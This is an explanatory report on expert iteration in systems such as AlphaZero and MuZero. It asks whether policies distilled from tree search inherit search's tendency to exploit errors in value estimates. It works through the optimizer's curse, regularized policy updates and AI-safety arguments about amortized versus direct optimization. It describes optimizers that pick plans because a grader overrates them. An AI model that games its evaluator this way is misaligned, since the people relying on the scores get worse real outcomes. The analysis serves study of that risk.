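# Do policies distilled from search inherit the exploitation of value estimates?

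## How a policy is trained from search, and what exploiting an evaluator means

Expert iteration trains a neural network to make decisions by having it imitate a search, a slower procedure that tries out possible courses of action, scores where they lead, and picks the one that scores best. The network learns to make the same choice without looking ahead, and the improved network then guides the next round of search. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Researchers have since applied related methods to control tasks and language models.

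A policy maps a situation to probabilities over the available actions, and here it is always a neural network. An evaluator scores positions or plans during search. It may be another network, a model that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks formal proofs. Distillation means training a network to reproduce the choices of a slower procedure, in this case a search.

Evaluators make mistakes, and a search for the highest score tends to pick options that the evaluator scores too highly. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on the search still has this tendency when it runs without the search. Some hold that the network inherits it, and others that distillation protects against it. A third view is that the answer depends on whether anything corrects the evaluator during training.

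### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a single network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the board position. The policy head outputs p, a probability for every move. The value head outputs v, an estimate of the game's result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network starts with random weights, so its first moves and estimates are uninformative.

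AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass through the tree is a simulation. It starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. At every step it takes the move a with the largest value of

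$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This selection rule is called PUCT. *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2020) gives it in the form that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used for Go. Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates that earlier simulations returned after playing a. P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move (its visits), and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q. A move that the policy head favours and the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks with each visit to that move. The numerator grows as the search visits other moves, so the search eventually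 returns to a rarely visited move. After enough simulations, the bonuses become small and the choice depends mainly on Q.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the move probabilities as the P values for the next moves, then passes v back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the policy head gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Simulations through A return 0.10 on average, and simulations through B return 0.20. The constant is 5, the value that *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) used for the board game Hex. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used per move in training, roughly 650 have gone through A and 150 through B, so B's share has risen from 10 per cent to about 18. If the network learned these shares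 exactly, a second search of the same position with the same averages would raise B to about 30 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whether B is really the better move or the value head overrates the positions it leads to.

The policy head learns from the visit counts. AlphaZero converts them into search probabilities π, with each move's probability proportional to its visits. In training games it draws its move at random from π, which keeps the games varied, and in matches it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities at the start of each training search, so that a move the network considers very unlikely still has some chance of a visit.

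The program plays both sides of each training game. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, again −1, 0 or +1, and every position from the game becomes a training example consisting of the position, its π and the result from the viewpoint of the player to move. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a combined loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

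Minimising the squared difference between z and v trains the value head to predict the results of actual games. The middle term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the search's, so this term distils the search into the policy. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. In chess, training took 44 million games and 700,000 weight updates.

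The value head learns from the game result z, which the rules determine. The policy head learns from the search's visit counts, and z does not appear in its part of the loss. If a search spends 600 of its 800 visits on a losing move, the policy head learns to favour that move, even if the game ends in defeat. The policy head gets a better target only after training on the defeat lowers v and a later search, using the corrected v, spends its visits on other moves.

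*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name "expert iteration", calling the search the expert and the network the apprentice. It tested what an apprentice should copy in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite edges of a board. One network learned only the move that the search finally chose, and another learned the full distribution of visits. Both failed to predict the search's move about 47 per cent of the time, but the network trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger (a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four). Anthony and colleagues explained that when the search divides its visits between two moves of similar strength, confusing them does little harm, and the visit-based loss penalises that mistake less.

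How closely a policy matches the search it was trained on varies a good deal. After further rounds of data, the Hex apprentice, looking no moves ahead, won 87 of 162 games against the basic search it had imitated, which had no network to guide it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with its search and 3,055 without. A network that much weaker than its search cannot be reproducing all of the search's choices, good or bad. The gap can also narrow during training. In the 2019 Hex experiments, adding tree search raised a network's rating by 481 points early in one training run and by 171 at the end of it.

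### Direct and amortized optimization

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at an AI safety company, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of producing an answer. Direct optimization computes the answer afresh for each situation, by comparing options against a score. If Ĵ(s,a) is the score that an evaluator gives to action a in situation s, a direct optimizer returns

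$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \hat J(s,a)$$

Amortized optimization starts from a stock of solved cases and learns a mapping from situations to answers. At the moment of use it only applies the mapping. With φ for the weights of the learned policy and L for a measure of mismatch, training looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_s L\big(\pi_\phi(s),\, a^*(s)\big)$$

The evaluator's score affects this second expression only through the solutions a*(s). The word "amortized" refers to spreading the computation needed to collect the solutions over many later answers, each of which takes little computation. Amos (2023), in *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, describes such methods as suited to repeatedly solving similar instances of one problem, and as many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary optimization.

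According to Millidge, with unlimited computing power a direct optimizer would find the option with the highest score, while an amortized one would find the best statistical summary of the solutions in its data. A direct optimizer therefore encounters errors in the score while choosing, and may find an overrated option that nobody has seen before, whereas a purely amortized one can only reflect errors that affected its training data.

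AlphaZero combines direct and amortized optimization. Its search is direct, since it compares moves afresh in each position, but it relies on two amortized quantities, the policy head's probabilities and the value head's estimates. Millidge describes AlphaGo in the same way, with direct optimization at its core. If the search is removed and the network plays its most probable move, the resulting player is amortized, at least in form. In this report, "distilled policy" means this player. Millidge expects amortized optimizers to be safer than direct ones, because their behaviour should stay close to their training data.

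### Why the highest score is usually too high

A search exploits an evaluator when it selects an option because the evaluator overrates it, rather than because the option is good. Random error in the evaluator is enough to cause this. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes the effect in decision analysis, where firms rank projects by estimated value. Suppose the estimate for each option is its true value plus an error that averages zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the winning option's estimate is biased upward because an option is more likely to win when its error is positive.

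Their illustration has three options, each truly worth zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. For n options of equal worth the winner's expected error is

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. A given option has error x with density φ(x). The other n − 1 errors all lie below x with probability Φ(x) raised to the power n − 1, and the factor n is there because any of the options may be the winner. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the largest and smallest of n such draws, which by symmetry is twice E. Halving his figures gives 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100. His approximation for large n puts the figure for 1,000 at about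 3.2. More search makes the overrating worse, then, but at a falling rate.

When options are equally good, the curse only makes the chooser overestimate the value of the one chosen. When they differ, an error can also make the chooser pick a worse option over a better one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected figures in their earlier paper that had made the effect look too small. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first printed, and the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall drops to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98 per cent. The curse is strongest when the evaluator's errors are large compared with the real differences between options.

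Errors usually vary in size between options, which adds a further bias. Suppose twenty options have the same true value and errors that average zero, but the errors have standard deviation 1 for ten options and 3 for the other ten. The top score will nearly always belong to one of the noisier ten. For a learned evaluator, the noisy options tend to be unfamiliar ones, so a search for high scores drifts towards situations where the evaluator has had little training. This can happen even if the evaluator is accurate on familiar cases. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about policies chosen using a predictive model, where optimization can systematically exploit the model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well.

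AlphaZero's search partly protects against evaluation errors by averaging. Traditional chess programs score a position by minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best-scoring move, and Silver and colleagues point out that this carries the largest errors up to the root of the tree. MCTS averages evaluations instead, so errors tend to cancel over a large subtree if they are independent of one another. Suppose each position's error has an independent part with standard deviation 1, and the search averages 100 positions for each of ten equally good moves. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of a move's error to 0.1, and the expected overrating of the highest-scoring move from 1.54 to about 0.15. If all the positions that follow a given move also share an error with standard deviation 0.5, the expected overrating rises to about 0.79, and further averaging cannot bring it below 0.77.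 PUCT makes the overrating slightly worse because it sends most simulations down lines that already score well, which gives those lines more weight in the averages.

Common errors of this sort arise when an evaluator has a blind spot, a class of situations that it systematically misjudges.

### What a distilled policy could inherit

A chess evaluator might overrate any position in which a player has a far-advanced pawn, causing a search that relies on it to push pawns too eagerly in thousands of training games. A network trained on those games could learn quite different things from them.

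The policy network could learn the pawn pushes from search. Its training targets include the visit counts from the bad searches, so it pushes the pawn in those positions and, since networks generalise, in similar ones. It has inherited particular bad choices that the search made because the evaluator overrated them. The network need not contain any estimate of what an advanced pawn is worth. Training on enough new targets from searches with a better evaluator would correct these choices.

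A distilled policy could also share the evaluator's blind spot and misjudge advanced pawns wherever they appear. Some sharing is likely in AlphaZero, because its policy and value heads draw on one network. Silver and colleagues found that merging AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks made it about 600 Elo points stronger, which they attribute mainly to the shared representation. Yet a blind spot in a distilled policy is weak evidence that the search transmitted it. If the training games never included some kind of position, both heads will handle it badly, and so would a policy trained on the same games with no search involved.

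The remaining possibility is that the network learned to do what the search did, comparing moves internally, scoring the outcomes and preferring the highest. Such a network would also be subject to the optimizer's curse. It could find new, unsound ways of advancing a pawn in positions that no training search visited. The loss function does not settle whether this happens, because it depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how the network computed them. Millidge thinks a network that computes its answer in a fixed number of steps is poorly suited to running a search, though he says he is quite unsure.

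We should expect different mistakes under each of these possibilities. A policy that only repeats bad choices should go wrong in and around the positions where the search went wrong. A policy with the blind spot should go wrong wherever advanced pawns appear, whether or not the search ever blundered there. A policy that searches internally should prefer, in a new position, whichever line its internal scoring overrates most. Bad play by a distilled policy is therefore weak evidence for any one of these possibilities until someone checks which pattern the mistakes follow.

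### Misled by its own evaluator, or beaten by an opponent

In all of these cases, the agent's own search causes the failure by picking a plan that its evaluator overrates. The failure would occur even if there were no other agents.

A second kind of failure requires an opponent. Researchers can hold one agent fixed (the victim) and train another (the adversary) solely to beat it. The victim may do no optimizing itself, since even a program that looks up its moves in a fixed table has weaknesses that a persistent opponent will find. So when a trained opponent defeats a strong Go program, as has happened, the defeat shows that the program misjudges some class of positions. It doesn't show that the program's search favored overrated positions on its own, or that its policy acquired the weakness through distillation.

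The two failures can combine when an adversary steers play towards a position that the victim's evaluator overrates and the victim's search then chooses moves that keep the game there. Varying the amount of search helps to tell them apart. If an agent's own search is exploiting errors in a frozen evaluator, one that is not retrained on the results of the choices it leads to, more search should raise the scores of the plans it picks while its real results stall or decline, even with no opponent present. If an adversary has found a weakness, more search may well help the victim, because it can detect the trap a few moves earlier.

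Self-play falls somewhere between the two. AlphaZero's training opponent plays to win, so it tests the evaluator as an outsider would, but it is a copy with the same value head and the same gaps. If both sides overrate White's chances in some position and the copy playing Black misses the refutation, White may go on to win. The result z then enters the training data and appears to confirm the estimate.

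## The case that a distilled policy inherits the exploitation

Errors that self-play fails to expose stay in the evaluator. Because of the optimizer's curse, a search that relies on the evaluator chooses overrated options too often, and the network is trained on those choices. The network therefore learns to give those options a high probability. In expert iteration, the network's probabilities then guide the next search, which spends more of its simulations on the same options and produces a training target that favors them even more.

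If this is right, removing the search after training doesn't remove the exploitation, because the network has already learned it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) studied where planning helps MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. Across control tasks, Atari games, puzzles and 9×9 Go, planning was most useful during learning, for computing the network's targets and generating its data. The paper studied the benefits of search rather than its errors, but both reach the network through these targets and data.

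Two readers of Millidge's post for Conjecture made the same point against his expectation that amortized optimizers will be safer, though neither offered an experiment. One argued that a developer with a lot of computing power would use it to generate more experience rather than to fit a fixed dataset more closely. If that experience includes the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, "the amortised agent will learn to produce them". The developer would then have to prune the data, which the reader suspected would be as hard as pruning the search. The reader allowed an exception for data gathered in a way that never visits the bad states. The other reader objected that moving the problem to data quality does not solve it, since almost any problem disappears given a dataset that demonstrates the right answer.

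In expert iteration, the distilled policy proposes the plans that the search chooses among, so they are not a random sample. If earlier rounds taught the policy to favour overrated plans, even a search over two or three plans begins with a shortlist of overrated ones. Choosing among a few plans instead of thousands may therefore not be safer, even though the expected overrating of the winner grows with the number of options.

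### Search as a regularized improvement of the policy

How much a round of search and training changes the policy depends on how the search combines the evaluator's scores with the policy's existing probabilities. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, give an explicit rule. They designed Gumbel MuZero, a variant of MuZero that learns from very few simulations, and named it after the random noise it uses to pick which moves to try. Its training target is

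$$\pi' = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{logits} + \sigma(\text{completed}Q)\big)$$

The logits are the policy's scores for each move before it converts them into probabilities, and softmax does the converting, by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total. CompletedQ is the search's value estimate for each move it visited. For a move it did not visit, the rule substitutes an estimate of the policy's average value, so that the move gains no advantage or disadvantage. The function σ can be any increasing transformation. If σ multiplies the values by 1/λ, the rule becomes

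$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{q(b)/\lambda}}$$

where q(a) is the evaluator's score for move a after any search. The new policy is the old one reweighted by the scores, and a smaller λ gives the scores more influence. The network then trains to reduce the mismatch between its own probabilities and π′.

The same formula solves an optimization problem. Among all probability distributions y over the moves, π′ has the largest value of

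$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(y,\pi)$$

The first term is the average score of a move drawn from y. The second is a penalty, called a regularizer, for departing from the current policy, and λ is its weight. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

AlphaZero trains on visit counts and contains no such formula, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that its visit counts approximately solve a closely related problem. The difference is that the divergence runs the other way, as KL(π, y), and this changes the solution to

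$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here N is the number of visits, |A| the number of legal moves, c the constant in the PUCT rule, and α the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier two-move example, c was 5, the search made 800 visits, and the policy gave the moves 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives λ as about 0.18 and the second move's share as 0.19, which agrees with the roughly 150 of 800 visits that PUCT gave it.

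λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of N, so four times as many simulations halve the weight of the penalty, and the target depends more on the evaluator and less on the existing policy. Visit counts respond to a new high score with a delay, because the search must spend many further simulations on a move before its share of visits reflects the score. Grill and colleagues consider this a defect and replaced the visit counts with the exact solution, which responds at once. With only 5 simulations per move on the Atari game Ms Pacman, most of the resulting gain came from the better training target. With 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference. Their evaluator was learning from real rewards, and a faster route from score to policy helps as long as the scores are mostly right, but it would pass on a mistaken score just as quickly.

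### Three moves and a frozen evaluator

Suppose a position has three legal moves whose true chances of winning are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. The evaluator scores them 0.58, 0.56 and 0.80, so it is nearly right about the first two and badly overrates the worst. Before the loop begins, the policy has already learned sensible probabilities for the moves: 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Assume that λ is 0.1, the search scores all three moves, the network learns each target exactly, and the evaluator stays fixed.

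In the first round, the rule multiplies the three probabilities by e^5.8, e^5.6 and e^8, which are about 330, 270 and 2,981. The products are 198, 95 and 149. Dividing them by their total of 442 gives 0.45, 0.21 and 0.34, which are the starting probabilities for the next round.

| Round | Best move | Second move | Overrated move | Average score | True win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
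| 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The last two columns average the evaluator's scores and the true chances of winning, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The policy's average score rises every round, while its true chance of winning falls from 0.57 to 0.31.

Without distillation, every search of the position would start from the original policy's probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Each search would give the overrated move a probability of 0.34, so a player that always takes the most probable move would never choose it. With distillation, that player still makes the best move after one round but makes the worst after two, even without any search. Distillation compounds the error here because the original policy's low probability for the move limited how much the search could raise it, and training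 replaces that probability with a higher one.

The same thing happens to moves that start with much lower probabilities. Each round multiplies the odds of the overrated move against the best one by e^2.2, or about 9, because the scores differ by 0.22 and λ is 0.1. A move that started at one in a million would overtake the best move in the seventh round if the search scored it every time. In practice, a small search would almost never try such a move. Under Danihelka and colleagues' rule, an unvisited move gets no boost, so an error the search has not found cannot grow.

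After k rounds, the probabilities are those that a single round would produce with λ divided by k:

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{k\,q(a)/\lambda}$$

Three rounds at 0.1 therefore equal one round at 0.033 from the original policy. In this example, the loop can't do worse than a sufficiently strong search against the same frozen evaluator, which would also settle on the overrated move. Distillation lets a series of weak searches add up to a strong one. Compounding is less of a concern when the search is already very strong, because that search exploits the evaluator fully on its own. With the default settings that Danihelka and colleagues report, σ multiplies the scores by at least 50, not 10, and one round would raise the overrated move's probability above 0.999.

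On Ms Pacman, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2 simulations per move and no larger search at test time, while ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer. Two simulations reveal very little about a position, so the agent must have built its skill from small gains that compounded over many rounds of training. The result is not evidence that errors compound in the same way, because the agent's value estimates were also learning from the game's rewards.

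The visit-count formula gives a similar path with the same λ. The overrated move's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, 0.86 and 0.96 over three rounds, whereas it is 0.60 in every round if the starting policy stays fixed. So the rise does not depend on the particular form of the penalty, although its speed does.

### Why the improvement guarantee does not prevent this

Expert iteration relies on search producing a better policy than the one it started from. Danihelka and colleagues prove this for their rule, provided the search evaluates the moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to robot-style control, also lists reliable value estimates among the conditions for improvement.

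*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties a rule can have. A rule is a greedification operator if, for any set of scores, the new policy has at least as high an average score as the old one. It is a policy improvement operator if the new policy performs at least as well in every situation, and better in some unless the old policy was already optimal. The exponential rule always has the first property, and it is guaranteed to have the second when the scores are exact.

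A short calculation shows where the properties part. Write β for 1/λ, and let β rise from zero, so that the policy moves gradually from π to π′. With w(a) for the true value of a move, the rates of change are

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \operatorname{Var}(q), \qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[w] = \operatorname{Cov}(w,q)$$

with the averages, variance and covariance all taken over the policy at that β. A variance is never negative, so the average score can only rise. The true value rises or falls according to whether scores and true values tend to go up together among the moves the policy currently favours. In the example they do not, because the one move that scores far above the others is also by far the worst.

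An evaluator's errors can therefore be harmless. If it overrated all three moves by 0.2, nothing would change. If it scored the worst move 0.45, which is 0.15 too high, that move's share would still drop from 0.05 to about 0.015 in the first round. The argument for inheritance applies only if the errors reverse the order of the moves and the search finds them.

Search can also make a policy worse when every score is correct, and this is not exploitation. Danihelka and colleagues give the example of three moves with true values 0, 0 and 1 and policy probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A search that tries only the two most probable moves and takes the better one always gets 0, whereas a move drawn from the policy is worth 0.2 on average. A network trained on that search would inherit a bad choice, but the cause would be that the search tried too few moves.

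### What the argument assumes about the network and the evaluator

To inherit the exploitation, the network has to be able to learn the search's errors. In the example it copies each target exactly, but real networks often fall well short of their search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Imperfect copying delays the result without changing it, as long as the network moves toward the target. If it covers only half the distance each round, the overrated move's probability goes to 0.19, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.81 over four rounds. The consistency of the error matters much more. If the evaluator overrates advanced pawns wherever they occur, the network can easily learn to overrate them too. If the evaluator overrates one move in one position and a different move in a nearly identical one, the network has no pattern to learn and may just average over the mistakes.

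The regularizer gives some protection against a bad score by limiting how far the policy can move in one round. Danihelka and colleagues tested this on Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the screen does not show everything that matters. Performance got worse when they scaled the scores up so far that the policy's prior probabilities had little effect on the search. But the policy can still move further over several rounds, because the penalty always pulls towards the current policy. In the example, that policy is already mostly wrong by the third round.

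A rule that took account of how uncertain each score is would offer more. Oren and colleagues derive one by treating each score as the true value plus random error. They multiply a move's estimated advantage over the policy's average by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where τ² is the variance they expect among true advantages and σ² is the error variance for that move. In tests that included 9×9 Go, chess and control tasks, the rule and practical approximations to it improved aggregate performance. This is indirect support for the inheritance argument, since discounting unreliable scores would be unlikely to help unless the usual update was passing some of their errors to the policy. The tests measured how well the agents performed, though, and not which mistakes their policies had picked up.

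Suppose the overrated move in the example had an error variance nine times τ², so that the rule counted only a tenth of its advantage, and the rule took the other two scores at face value. The move would reach 0.14 after three rounds instead of 0.98, but it would still be rising. Oren and colleagues assume that errors average zero, whereas a blind spot shifts the score in the same direction every time, and the evaluator's output may not indicate any uncertainty about it.

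The remaining assumption is that nothing corrects the evaluator while the policy trains. The effect compounds only if the evaluator's estimate stays at 0.80 as the policy plays the move more often. AlphaZero generally doesn't meet this condition because game results keep retraining its value head, so the example applies to AlphaZero only for errors that self-play doesn't correct.

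## The case that distillation protects

In the three-move example, a policy trained against a frozen evaluator ended up playing the overrated move almost every time. A strong enough search against the same evaluator would have played it at once. Distillation can still protect against the evaluator's errors, at least in part, if the network makes fewer exploitative choices than the search it learned from would make in the same positions. There are reasons to expect this in how the network acts, how it learns, and how it affects later searches.

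### Acting without comparing plans

A larger search compares more lines of play, which makes the optimizer's curse worse. A distilled policy produces its move probabilities in one pass, without comparing any lines. Playing the most probable move still means taking the highest of a set of numbers that contain errors, so some of the curse remains. But these numbers estimate how often past searches chose each move, and in Go there are at most 362 of them (361 points and the option to pass), regardless of computing power.

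Suppose the evaluator badly overrates a position twelve moves ahead that no search in training ever reached. A player that runs 800 simulations per move in training and 80,000 in a match may find that position during the match and steer the game toward it. The distilled policy evaluates only the current position, and none of its training targets depended on the overrated one. It can inherit only the errors that training searches found and any it wrongly generalizes from them.

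*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) uses the term "decision-time planning" for methods, such as tree search, that compute a policy for the current situation by planning with a model. Distillation lets a developer drop this step after training. The loss in performance might be small in the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied, where planning helped most during learning, but it is large in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's rating was much lower without search.

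Millidge makes the general version of this argument. Given enough computing power, he writes, a direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily from anything it did before, because it is limited mainly by the computation needed to search an exponentially growing tree. An amortized agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes, and he doubts that current networks generalize accurately very far from their training data. He regards this limit as intended, because an amortized agent models its dataset and not the space of all possible solutions. His example is a language model asked for a textbook from 2100. However well it models its training text, it should produce at most what people of the model's own time would guess such a book contains.

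He draws two conclusions about safety. First, an amortized agent uses extra computing power to fit its data better, so if unsafe outcomes are unlikely under that data, a more powerful agent should be safer, and the main remaining risk is misgeneralization. Second, designers can influence an amortized agent through its dataset as well as its reward function, whereas only the reward function matters for a direct optimizer of unlimited power.

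Some alignment researchers make a related distinction between an agent that uses a grader, meaning anything that scores plans, and an agent whose only goal is a high score from one. The second kind will look for plans that fool the grader, since those plans score highest. The researchers argue that nobody has to build such an agent, because training can use scores to shape how an agent tends to choose, and the resulting agent may consider two or three plans without looking for the highest-scoring plan possible.

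A distilled policy seems to fit this description, because the evaluator's scores shape its weights during training but play no part when it acts. The researchers concede that such an agent can still choose an overrated plan, though it does not look for one. In expert iteration, however, the network learns by imitating a search that did look for the highest score, so it may still play the moves a score-maximizer picked, even if it has no such aim itself.

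### Replies about the data and about hidden search

Millidge's first conclusion depends on the data giving little probability to unsafe outcomes. In expert iteration, the search produces the data, and whether its choices are sound is the point in dispute. The reader who argued that enough exploration will put the unwanted solutions into the dataset is right. An amortized agent's tendency to stay near its past behaviour does not help either, because that behaviour changes with every round, as it did in the three-move example.

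Another reader of the Conjecture post objected that modelling a distribution does not make a system benign, because one can describe almost any behaviour as modelling some distribution. This reader thought Millidge had mistaken a fact about how current networks generalize for a consequence of the type of method. A third reader doubted that anyone could predict misgeneralization from scaling laws, which relate a network's size, its data and its error. Researchers measure those laws on familiar data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet.

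These objections show that a policy isn't safe just because it is amortized. But it is still true that if no search during training found an overrated plan, the policy can choose that plan only through generalization, whereas a search at the moment of acting could find it directly.

Millidge himself raises the more serious threat to that narrower point, which is that the network may learn to search internally. He says this could happen within a single pass, as when language models learn to solve linear regression problems, possibly by an internal procedure like gradient descent. It could also happen across several passes, when a model's outputs become its later inputs and can carry intermediate results, as when a language model writes out its reasoning. The second route is of little use to a Go policy that plays without search, because nothing carries over from one move's computation to the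 next except the moves on the board.

One commenter thought Millidge was too confident in doubting the single-pass route, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and the space of networks without loops is very large. Another pointed out that behaviour that looks goal-directed does not prove that a network is running a search, because learned rules of thumb may produce the same behaviour. Only examining trained networks can settle this.

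If a network does search internally, the claim that nothing compares plans when it acts is false, and distillation would only limit exploitation. The internal search would exploit whatever scoring the network had learned, but the network's layers fix the amount of search. An operator can increase an external tree search a hundredfold before an important match, but the network has no way to use more computing power, so its exploitation could not grow without limit.

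### Errors that the network cannot predict

A network gives similar answers in positions that look similar to it. So if the evaluator's errors are unrelated to any feature the network can detect, the network cannot learn where the search went wrong. It learns only what the search usually does.

To make this exact, let x stand for everything about a position that affects the network's answer. Among all positions with the same x, suppose the search plays move a with frequency f(a|x). The network has to give one set of probabilities p to the whole group, and its average training loss over the group is

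$$-\sum_a f(a|x)\log p(a) = \text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}(f,p)$$

The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals f. A network trained to that minimum therefore gives each move a probability equal to how often the search chose it in positions that look alike.

Now take a group in which the search always has two moves to choose from. A is truly better than B by an amount g. The evaluator overrates B relative to A by

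$$e = m(x) + r$$

where m(x) is the average error in positions that look like x. The remainder r varies from one position to the next, in ways the network cannot detect, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The search plays B whenever e is greater than g. The network's most probable move is B only if the search played B in more than half of the group, and this happens only when m(x) is greater than g. The remainder r has dropped out of the condition. The network inherits the mistake only where the predictable part of the error is larger than the real difference between the moves.

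For example, suppose A wins 60 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, so that g is 0.10. One evaluator adds an independent random error with standard deviation 0.10 to each move's score in each position. A search that takes the higher score then plays B in about 24 per cent of positions. A second evaluator is exact except in the 24 per cent of positions that contain an advanced pawn, where it overrates B by 0.20. The two searches lose equally often, but networks trained on them lose at different rates.

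| Evaluator's errors | Search plays B | Search's win chance | Network plays B | Network's win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible pattern | 24% | 0.576 | Never | 0.600 |
| Follow advanced pawns | 24% | 0.576 | 24% | 0.576 |

In the table, the network plays its most probable move. It plays better than the search it was trained on when the errors have no pattern, but copies every mistake when they do.

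Repeated rounds widen the difference. Suppose a network starts at even probabilities and uses the exponential update from the earlier example, with λ at 0.1 and both evaluators frozen. With patternless errors, its probability for the better move rises to 0.68, 0.78 and 0.85 over three rounds, because the true difference between the moves accumulates while the errors average out in each round. With the evaluator that misjudges advanced pawns, the worse move's probability rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Errors therefore compound only if the network can learn them, which the earlier example assumed by letting the network learn each target exactly.

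The filter protects only a player that takes the most probable move. A player that samples its move from the network's probabilities would play B 24 per cent of the time under either evaluator, and would do no better than the search. AlphaZero samples moves in its training games from the search's own probabilities, so many of the mistakes still affect which positions enter the data.

Errors that average zero can also survive distillation if they are larger for some moves than for others. Suppose a position has five solid moves, each truly worth 0.60, and one speculative move worth 0.55. The evaluator's errors average zero for all six, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the solid moves and 0.20 for the speculative one. In positions of this type, the speculative move comes out on top about 36 per cent of the time and each solid move about 13 per cent. The network learns these frequencies,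 so a player that always picks its most probable move plays the worst of the six every time. The search played that move only about a third of the time, so distillation has made play worse even though the evaluator has no bias towards any move. Adding up the probabilities of similar moves before choosing would avoid this mistake.

How much the filter removes also depends on the network. A larger network distinguishes more positions, and one that sees the same opening thousands of times can memorize what the search does there. A frozen evaluator gives the same wrong score each time, so the error in those positions is predictable. A network that fits the targets more closely then also copies their errors more closely, which runs against Millidge's expectation that more computing power makes an amortized agent safer.

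The evaluator's mistakes are rarely random in the required sense, because the evaluator is usually a network itself and its errors depend on the features it has learned to detect. AlphaZero's policy and value heads also share one network, so if the value head misjudges a feature of the current board, the policy head can probably detect that feature too. But if the search prefers a move because the evaluator overrates a position twelve moves later, the policy can predict that choice only if it can anticipate the later position. So the filter should work best on errors that depend on the details of a long line of play, and worst on errors tied to a visible feature of the current board.

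However, distillation does not separate those deep errors from deep insights. A sacrifice that wins by force in twelve moves is as hard to predict from the board as a mistaken preference for the same move. A network that cannot predict the continuation will learn neither. AlphaGo Zero's loss of strength without search is consistent with this, since its network had missed much of what made the search good.

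The Hex results of Anthony and colleagues are weaker evidence that distillation protects than they might appear. Their apprentice, looking no moves ahead, won slightly more than half its games against the search it had imitated. Distillation may have discarded some of the search's errors, but two equally strong players would often produce a score at least that lopsided by chance.

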